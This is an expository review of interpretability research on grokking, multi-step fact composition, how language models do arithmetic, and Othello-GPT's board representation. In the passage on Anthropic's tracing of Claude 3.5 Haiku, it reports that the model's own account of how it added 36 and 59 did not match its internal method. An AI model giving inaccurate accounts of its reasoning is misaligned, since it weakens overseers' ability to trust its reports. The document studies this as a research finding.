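The networks that grokked modular arithmetic saw the same few thousand examples repeatedly, and every example followed one rule. A language model sees most of its training text about once, and that text draws on a great many different tasks. The four positions differ first on whether the pressure towards general circuits also acts in language model training. Searching for late jumps in accuracy can't settle this, because a late jump is neither necessary for a general solution nor proof of one.

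### When the delay disappears

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) treat grokking as a race between memorization and generalization. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table for various prime moduli, and measured how many epochs each needed to answer 99% of the other half correctly. To time memorization separately, they trained the same networks on random answers containing the same amount of information.

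The outcome depended on network size. The smallest networks learned neither the examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized before they had time to memorize, so their training and test accuracy rose together. Only networks above a second size threshold memorized first and generalized later.

The threshold exists because memorization speeds up faster than generalization as networks grow. Song and Ye found that memorization time depends almost entirely on *f*, the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the answers would fill:

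memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11*f*) epochs.

They estimated capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter. For modulus 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, enough to fill a network of 55,000 parameters. A network with about 110,000 parameters (*f* = 0.5) takes about 3,100 epochs to memorize them, while one with about 220,000 (*f* = 0.25) takes only about 190. The same doubling in size cuts the time to generalize by only about half.

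Across ten primes, the network size at which the two measured times cross closely tracked the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye counted a network size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs from different random starts showed a delay.

A larger modulus means more examples, which slows memorization but not generalization. Song and Ye extrapolated from primes up to 139 that no network of any size would grok consistently beyond a critical prime of about 168. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. They found five cases of consistent grokking beyond 168, across the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

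The networks without a delay still learned modular division, but they generalized immediately instead of grokking. Language models' training text usually contains far more information than their weights can store, so if the result carries over, general circuits could form during pretraining with no visible delay. That is a large extrapolation, since Song and Ye studied only modular arithmetic and had to recalibrate their predictions for each training setup.

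A network that generalizes immediately, without first memorizing answers, has no special cases for a general circuit to replace, so it hasn't consolidated in the strict sense. Evidence that language models contain general circuits therefore wouldn't show that those circuits replaced special cases.

### One task, several algorithms

High test accuracy also doesn't show which procedure a network has learned. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some added angles, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Zhong and colleagues call this method the *Clock*. Other transformers used a different method, the *Pizza*.

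The Pizza method finds the point halfway between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 3. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This doesn't work for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre, which is on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

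With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at modulus 59 the signal from the pairs closest to opposite is under 3% of full strength. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right. The Pizza network therefore reaches full accuracy by combining several unreliable copies of one method. This looks partly like a bag of heuristics, except that every copy applies the same rule to every pair.

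Networks that relied little on attention tended to use the Pizza, and widening a network made the Pizza more likely at a given level of attention. Scale can therefore change a network's algorithm without making it more general. Many networks fitted neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods largely unexplained.

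Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that all the sets share. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of circuits and concludes that both designs represent the numbers in equivalent ways.

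Much of this dispute is about how much detail should count when we compare algorithms. On either view, a network can implement a general solution in more than one way, so researchers can't rule out a general solution in a language model just because they don't find a familiar circuit.

### Combining two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied grokking on factual knowledge instead of arithmetic. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 must complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out any intermediate steps. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. They also trained it on many two-step facts, built from only 95% of the single facts. The remaining 5%, the reserved facts, appeared in training only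 on their own.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it answered at most 9.2% of unseen two-step questions correctly, even when they used familiar combinations of entity and relation. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly. But it never learned to combine two reserved facts, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues used patching to follow the change inside the network. At first the intermediate answer (Michelle) had little influence on the final one, which suggests that the network had memorized each two-step fact as a single unit. By the end, the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers used the result to look up the second.

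The proposed explanation for the change is that the general circuit is more efficient than memorization because it stores fewer facts. In one experiment, the training data contained 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step facts, so memorizing everything meant storing about 313,600 facts. The general circuit needed at most two copies of the single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper.

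This count implies that the ratio of two-step to single facts should matter more than the size of the dataset, which is what they found. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so the delay almost vanished. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no difference. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but the two results are compatible. Each new entity brings new facts that even a general circuit must store, whereas the trigonometric circuit needs nothing extra to handle new sums modulo 113.

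The same circuit explains why the network failed on reserved facts. The upper layers cannot retrieve facts stored in the lower layers, and training did not push the network to store a second copy of a fact that never served as a second step. Comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, avoid this problem because the network can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers. On these questions, the network did generalize to reserved facts, again after a long delay.

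#### What later experiments changed

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that the failure on composition was only partial. With still more training, their network could use a reserved fact as the first step if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. When they removed every training question that used certain ordinary facts as the second step, the network failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts second, though it could still use them first.

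Ye and colleagues trace the difference to reading order. A transformer is in the same state after reading "Barack's wife" whether the question stops there or continues, so practice on single facts also trains the first step of a longer question. Nothing comparable trains the second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, add that when a network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer, and its upper layers learn only to pass it on, not to look anything up.

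Two groups removed the obstacle by running the same layers more than once, which makes a fact stored in one place available for either step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained a four-layer block that takes its own output as input for the next round. With two rounds, it learned to combine reserved facts, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer, with the same depth of computation, never did. Increasing the number of rounds to four reduced the training needed from 7,000 epochs to about 2,000. Zhang and colleagues got similar results by sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their network.

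| Facts that had appeared in two-step training questions | Ordinary transformer | Transformer that reuses its layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both, each in the position needed | Generalizes after long training | Generalizes |
| Only the second | Generalizes later still | Generalizes |
| Only the first | Fails | Generalizes |
| Neither | Fails | Generalizes |

An ordinary transformer thus learns a rule for combining facts that works only for facts stored in the right layers. More training on the same data doesn't extend the rule, which counts against the idea that a preference for short programs will eventually produce a fully general procedure. The network's design limits which procedures it can learn through training. If the model writes down the intermediate answer, it avoids this limit, because its lower layers can then look up the second fact.

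He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question how much grokking itself contributes, even in networks that share layers, in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. When they added training questions that used every reserved fact in both positions, the network learned to answer by way of the intermediate entity within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million without the extra questions. Most of the delay in the original setting was therefore the time the network needed to extend a path that already worked for other facts to the poorly covered ones.

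When the added questions covered only the second position, accuracy on unseen questions still rose late, as in grokking, but the intermediate entity didn't appear in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake" grokking. It illustrates the warning in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that similar learning curves can have different causes.

They also taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. The networks with the intended circuit could immediately use a new fact as a first step, but needed much more training to use it as a second step. This weakens the results in the last column of the table, since those networks could combine facts they had trained on for a long time but not facts they had just learned.

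*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, cites evidence that natural text often has too few two-step facts relative to single facts to trigger grokking, and that adding synthetic two-step facts can trigger it. The survey also cites a finding that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, although training on shorter chains first reduces the amount required.

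### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and science. Scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many texts from the same field. When the model memorized texts later, it also took longer afterwards to improve on similar test questions. Li and colleagues call this *local* grokking because it happens at different times for different kinds of data.

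OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model routed different texts through more similar sets of experts, especially in the early layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from processing each text separately to sharing computation across texts. The difference between texts' routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. But any two quantities that change steadily over ten or fewer checkpoints will correlate strongly, and the same experts can perform different computations on two texts.

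Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning before the test makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. They also object that Li and colleagues defined grokking by training loss, with no held-out set for comparison. Li and colleagues' definition of memorization is also weak. They acknowledge that when a model sees each text about once, it can have a low loss on a text it hasn't reached yet. The model must then have generalized from other texts, so the delay may fall between an easy kind of generalization and a harder one.

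#### Grammar with and without familiar phrases

Muckatira and colleagues built a closer equivalent of a training and test set from pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They then searched the training text for the key phrase of each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". Pairs with a word-for-word match formed the *exposed* group, and the rest formed the *unexposed* group.

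The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters. They were trained for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and tested every 100 steps without fine-tuning. The main experiment consisted of three runs of the 60-million-parameter model. Accuracy reached 80% on the exposed pairs first, and on the unexposed pairs 100 to 900 steps later, depending on the run and the type of grammar. The smaller and larger models generally showed the same order.

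To check whether the lag was an accident of how the pairs were divided, the researchers randomly regrouped them 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. They counted a lag as significant if fewer than 50 of the random divisions produced one at least as long. Five types of grammar showed a significant lag in at least two runs, including subject-verb agreement and irregular past participles.

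These five types came from a collection of 67. The researchers excluded types that the models learned too early or not at all within 2,000 steps, and types with no suitable phrase or too few matches. Six remained, and one of those showed no lag. The selection was reasonable for studying a transition, but we can't infer from the result how common such lags are.

The shuffling test is also limited. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn grammar sooner for common words whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. The exposed group also includes phrases that first appeared near the end of the 2,000 steps, after the model had reached 80%. Dividing the pairs by word frequency as well as by exposure would help separate the effect of seeing a phrase from the effect of its words being common.

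Muckatira and colleagues also found that a few attention heads focused increasingly on the word that determines the correct form, such as "this" in the example. This suggests that the models were learning a grammatical rule. But the models may have added the rule while keeping memorized phrases, since accuracy would look the same either way. The short training window makes this harder to judge, because in modular addition the network removed its memorized answers last. The researchers cite copying as another ability that develops in this way, through circuits called induction heads.

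### A test with rare tasks

Researchers could test the efficiency argument's prediction about common and rare tasks without having to observe a delay. Under this argument, generalization depends on the number of different examples of a task, so training on more text about other things or repeating a rare task's few examples shouldn't lead the model to generalize. A larger model shouldn't help either, because it has more room to memorize those examples.

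The pretraining studies can't test this, because they didn't control how many different examples each task had. A suitable experiment would mix invented tasks into a language model's ordinary training text. Each task could be addition modulo 113 with its own set of symbols, and the number of different examples could range from 100 to 10,000 across tasks. Tasks with fewer examples would repeat them more often, so that all tasks appeared equally often. Researchers would then test the model on unseen sums without fine-tuning, and use patching to check whether a general circuit produced the answers.

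If efficiency determines whether a model generalizes, the model should generalize only on tasks with more than some number of distinct examples, and that number should stay about the same in larger models. The quantization model gives no reason to expect such a threshold, because these tasks are equally frequent. On the composition view, the model might generalize even on a task with 100 examples, by connecting that task's symbols to a circuit it had built for a task with more examples. Training a separate model on each small task alone would show whether generalization on that task had depended on a circuit from another.

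The experiment could also test for ungrokking. After the model had generalized on a task, the researchers would cut that task's training data to 100 examples, repeat them so that the task appeared as often as before, and continue training. The efficiency argument predicts that the model would go back to memorizing that task but keep its general circuits for the others.

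## How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is the best-studied test of whether language models contain general algorithms. Models learn it from ordinary text, and researchers know what a general solution could look like because a short, exact method exists. Most studies use numbers small enough to fit in a single token each, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

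### Rules in individual neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations. They searched for each model's arithmetic circuit on problems that the model answered correctly. Their most detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

In this model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, so it accounts for almost all of the model's performance on these problems. In each of these MLPs, about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for this computation.

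The researchers plotted when each of these neurons fires across all pairs of numbers. Some fire when an operand or the answer lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number or matches a pattern of digits, such as a 6 in the tens place. A few fire when the two operands are equal, and in division some fire mainly for a small set of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. An automatic test matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one of these types.

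For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both of the first two neurons, and only 158 gets one from all three, so it has the highest total score. Other neurons respond to just one operand, for instance because 226 is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

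To test whether the model depends on these rules, the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. It didn't fall further because several rules support each answer and some neurons fail to fire on problems their rule should cover. In a second experiment, the researchers removed neurons chosen separately for each problem from all the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

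On average, more rule neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

Nikankin and colleagues point out two limits of their method. People defined the rule types after looking at the plots, so the labels may not match the quantities the model uses. The models also read each number as one token. Column addition needs separate digits, so a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently.

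### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied an overlapping set of models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) and reached a different conclusion. They tested sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and argue that these models add by rotation, as small networks do in modular addition.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that a model's activations for a number *a* are close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period places the number on a circle, *a* places it along a line, and the combined shape is a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle. The table shows this for 36 + 59, with positions given as fractions of a full turn.

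| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles reduce errors caused by imprecision. As a rough test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers along it. The line fitted almost perfectly. But for answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

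"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching the helix's fitted values for one operand into a run on a different sum, then measuring how much the logit of the original sum's answer rose. The model's actual activations raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect.

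In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two operands to the last token position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. Their evidence is that the operands' helices go in and the sum's helix comes out, but a large enough set of special cases could produce the same result.

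GPT-J's wrong answers were ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. If the low answers came from range rules that ignore the carry, they would cluster in problems whose last digits add up to ten or more, but they didn't. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the last stage, where the period-10 signal also raises the scores of numbers ten away from the correct answer.

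### Whether the rules are parts of a rotation

In both accounts, attention heads gather the operands and later MLPs produce the answer through many small contributions. Many of the rules are also what we would expect from neurons that respond to positions on a circle.

| Rule found in a neuron | Possible counterpart in the helix |
|---|---|
| The answer is even | Circle with period 2 |
| An operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Circle with period 5 |
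| An operand ends in 8 | Circle with period 10 |
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | An arc of the period-100 circle, with the straight line to separate 150 from 50 |
| The answer is a multiple of 8 | None among the four periods |

The bag-of-heuristics and rotation accounts differ on whether the neurons work as a system. A bag of heuristics needs no internal representation of the sum. In the rotation account, groups of neurons jointly calculate where the sum lies on each circle, and later neurons use the result. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute to addition, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

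The two studies also focused on different models and used different test conditions. The helix for the sum fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark thought the Llama model probably uses a modified method. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in their tests, which used smaller numbers and included an instruction in the prompt, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B, where the evidence for rotation had been weaker. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the activations in a particular direction on its group's circle, by an amount that depends on the operands. Together, the pushes point to the position of the correct sum. Removing these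 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

At this layer, heuristic rules can be parts of a rotation. For example, two of the 28 neurons each look like a parity heuristic, distinguishing odd sums from even ones, but together they also make up the period-2 group. Removing just these two made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A whole group contributes to every sum in the range, although each neuron covers only some cases.

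The model also uses the same neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying activations from the months question into an addition prompt produced 14. When the model named the wrong month, the copied activations still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. This is direct evidence for composition, since one addition circuit serves several skills, each of which needs its own way of converting the sum into an answer.

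The model represents the months on a circle of twelve, but the circle doesn't appear at the last position until several layers after the model has computed the sum. A circular representation is therefore not enough to infer that a model adds by counting forward around the circle.

The 28 neurons don't fully explain addition. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods, because the remaining errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers. They also studied one layer closely, whereas Nikankin and colleagues catalogued 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. Many of the range and digit-pattern rules could belong to the later stage that turns the sum into a token, in which case the model may compute the sum itself with a general circuit.

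### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's researchers found a similar division of labour in 2025, when they traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's MLPs with a larger set of more interpretable units, called features, and tracked how features affected one another.

When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two main paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model can therefore get the right answer without a separate carry, as long as its estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

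Changing one path had roughly the expected effect on the answer to 36 + 59. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which is still close to the correct answer of 95 but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the feature for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

The last-digit path relies on a small memorized table, as column addition does. We should expect such tables because an ordinary neuron can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the operands. It fires if the weighted total of its inputs is high enough. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs have the same first operands and the same second operands. A neuron that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So we should expect narrow intermediate parts even in a network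 that adds in a general way.

The table entry for 6 + 9 is also active outside written sums. In one text, the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described column addition with a carried 1, so its explanation doesn't describe its internal method.

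These features could support either account. The two paths resemble the large and small circles of the helix, but some important features, such as those for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, don't fit any of the helix's periods. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the last layers. Anthropic's researchers describe the process as several heuristics that build on one another.

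### Sums written one digit at a time

How a model splits numbers into tokens can affect how it represents them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, tokenization determines whether periodic representations emerge. When each answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the optimizer.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs the carry from columns it hasn't yet written. According to the paper, it estimates this carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

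For 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the quantity to estimate is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives a carry of 1 and a first digit of 6, which matches the sum, 651. An error of 0.1 in the estimate would not change the digit. If the true value were 1.98, however, an error of 0.03 could push the estimate above 2 and make the digit one too high.

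The model's mistakes fit this description. They are typically off by one and cluster where the true value is close to a whole number. The activations also change smoothly with the size of the expected carry. Wen and colleagues could detect and correct many of the errors by reading the column sum and the carry estimate separately from the activations and checking whether they agreed with the output.

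This is closer to a single procedure than to a collection of special cases, because the same description applies to columns throughout the middle of the number. But the model estimates the carry imprecisely instead of computing it exactly, as column addition does. On this account, a wrong digit can result from noise in a general method, so occasional errors aren't enough to show that a model relies on heuristics.

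### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A general addition circuit should work whatever format the problem is in. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) searched for rule neurons in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They searched separately using symbols, word problems and Python code, and kept the neurons that appeared in all three. In the 8B model, a few hundred shared neurons per layer were almost enough for addition and subtraction, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact.

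The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from a separate circuit for each format.

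The repair experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears from the figures, because activations copied from a successful run on the same problem may carry the correct answer with them. The copied neurons come from layers where the answer is already forming, and many of them directly make particular answers more likely. The neurons' roles were also only partly stable across the three formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three, although the sets usually overlapped.

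de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on additions and subtractions written in digits and in words. For each model, they defined the numeric circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced its answers to problems in digits. They measured overlap as the number of neurons that two circuits share, divided by the number in either one.

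| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Models whose correct answers drew significantly more on that circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 12 of 13 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 11 of 13 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 9 of 13 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the numeric and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish, but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

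When a problem in words barely engaged the numeric circuit, the model's answer was almost always wrong. Correct answers were more likely with strong engagement, but far from certain. This suggests that models have no good separate method for sums in words, and that using the numeric circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. For example, a model could engage the circuit but misread one of the numbers.

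When de Varda and colleagues balanced the problems for accuracy, the circuit for any format, not just the numeric one, could predict success in the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted accuracy about as well as the numeric circuit did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. The researchers also note that they didn't link the circuits to algorithms. Two formats could share either a bag of heuristics or a rotation, so evidence of a shared circuit doesn't show which one the model has.

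### Changes with model size and training length

Larger models can be more accurate at arithmetic without clearly changing their method. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-70B got 99% of multiplications right, compared with 84% for Llama3-8B, while both got 97% of additions right. Removing the relevant rule neurons harmed both models. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have a more sophisticated bag of heuristics. Naganna and colleagues also found that Llama models of three sizes followed the same general pattern, and Anthropic's researchers saw the same structure in a small 18-layer model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

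These comparisons don't rule out a gradual change towards a general algorithm. Classifying neurons one at a time would make the parts of a rotation look like separate rules, whatever the model's size. None of these studies repeated Feucht and colleagues' group-level analysis on a series of models that differed only in size.

The main evidence on training length comes from Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues examined its checkpoints every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of rule neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' contribution to performance. Removing 25 matching rule neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier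 mechanism or that another mechanism later replaced them.

This looks more like accumulation than consolidation, but Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for testing the difference. Even at the end of training, it got only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but the answer to half of those problems was 0. Its lack of a general circuit therefore doesn't show whether one forms in a model that learns to add reliably.

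The removal experiment also can't distinguish the two accounts of addition, because removing the neurons that match a problem would ruin the answer whether they were independent rules or parts of a rotation. A better test would track the periodic groups during the training of a model that ends up adding as well as Llama-3.1-8B. If the neurons first act as separate rules and only later combine to represent the sum, the model has consolidated its heuristics, whereas groups that work together from the start would mean it had no separate heuristics to consolidate.

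## Rules of thumb, board models and search in game-playing networks

Researchers who study arithmetic in neural networks look at how a network computes a single answer. To play a game, a general procedure may also need a model of the current position and a way to work out where a move would lead. Researchers know the exact rules of these games and have long written programs that play them by search, so they know what to look for inside a network.

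### One model of the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The lists gave only the square played at each turn, such as C5 or D6, without the board or the rules.

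On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained small two-layer networks as probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. At the seventh layer, the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared Othello-GPT's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Edits worked equally well for boards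 that no legal game can reach, so the predictions can't have come from memorized training positions.

Simpler linear probes at first had error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced these errors to the choice of labels. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether that disc is black also depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a single direction to the activations flipped a disc in the network's represented board.

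Othello-GPT's internal board model does not explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the full set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough once few squares are empty, although editing the internal board still changed late-game predictions.

Depth also matters. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. They could read much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing this board representation had the expected effect only in a network with four layers. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a one-layer network has no later layer that could use the board.

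### Many local rules that compute it

These experiments show that Othello-GPT has a model of the board, but they don't show how it works out which discs have changed colour. In 2024, researchers looked for that computation in individual neurons. One neuron fires when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong because it fires even when B4 or C4 holds a disc of the other colour, and later layers then have to correct the result.

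The network seemed to get from the board to legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For 75% of these patterns, the researchers found neurons in three of the later layers that matched almost perfectly, each tied to a single move. Removing such neurons generally changed the probability of the matching move and hardly affected others. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

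Both findings can be true because they concern different stages of the network's computation. Many local rules write to one representation of the board, and many others read from it. Editing that representation changes the predicted moves, regardless of which rules produced it. Othello-GPT therefore seems to have a single model of the board but no single procedure for updating it.

A programmer would track the board by updating it after each move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this over a whole game because, as Nanda and colleagues note, a full chain of updates would need as many layers as moves, up to 60. Local rules may therefore be the best method available to this network, so its use of them is weak evidence that training produces heuristics even when a network could learn a general procedure.

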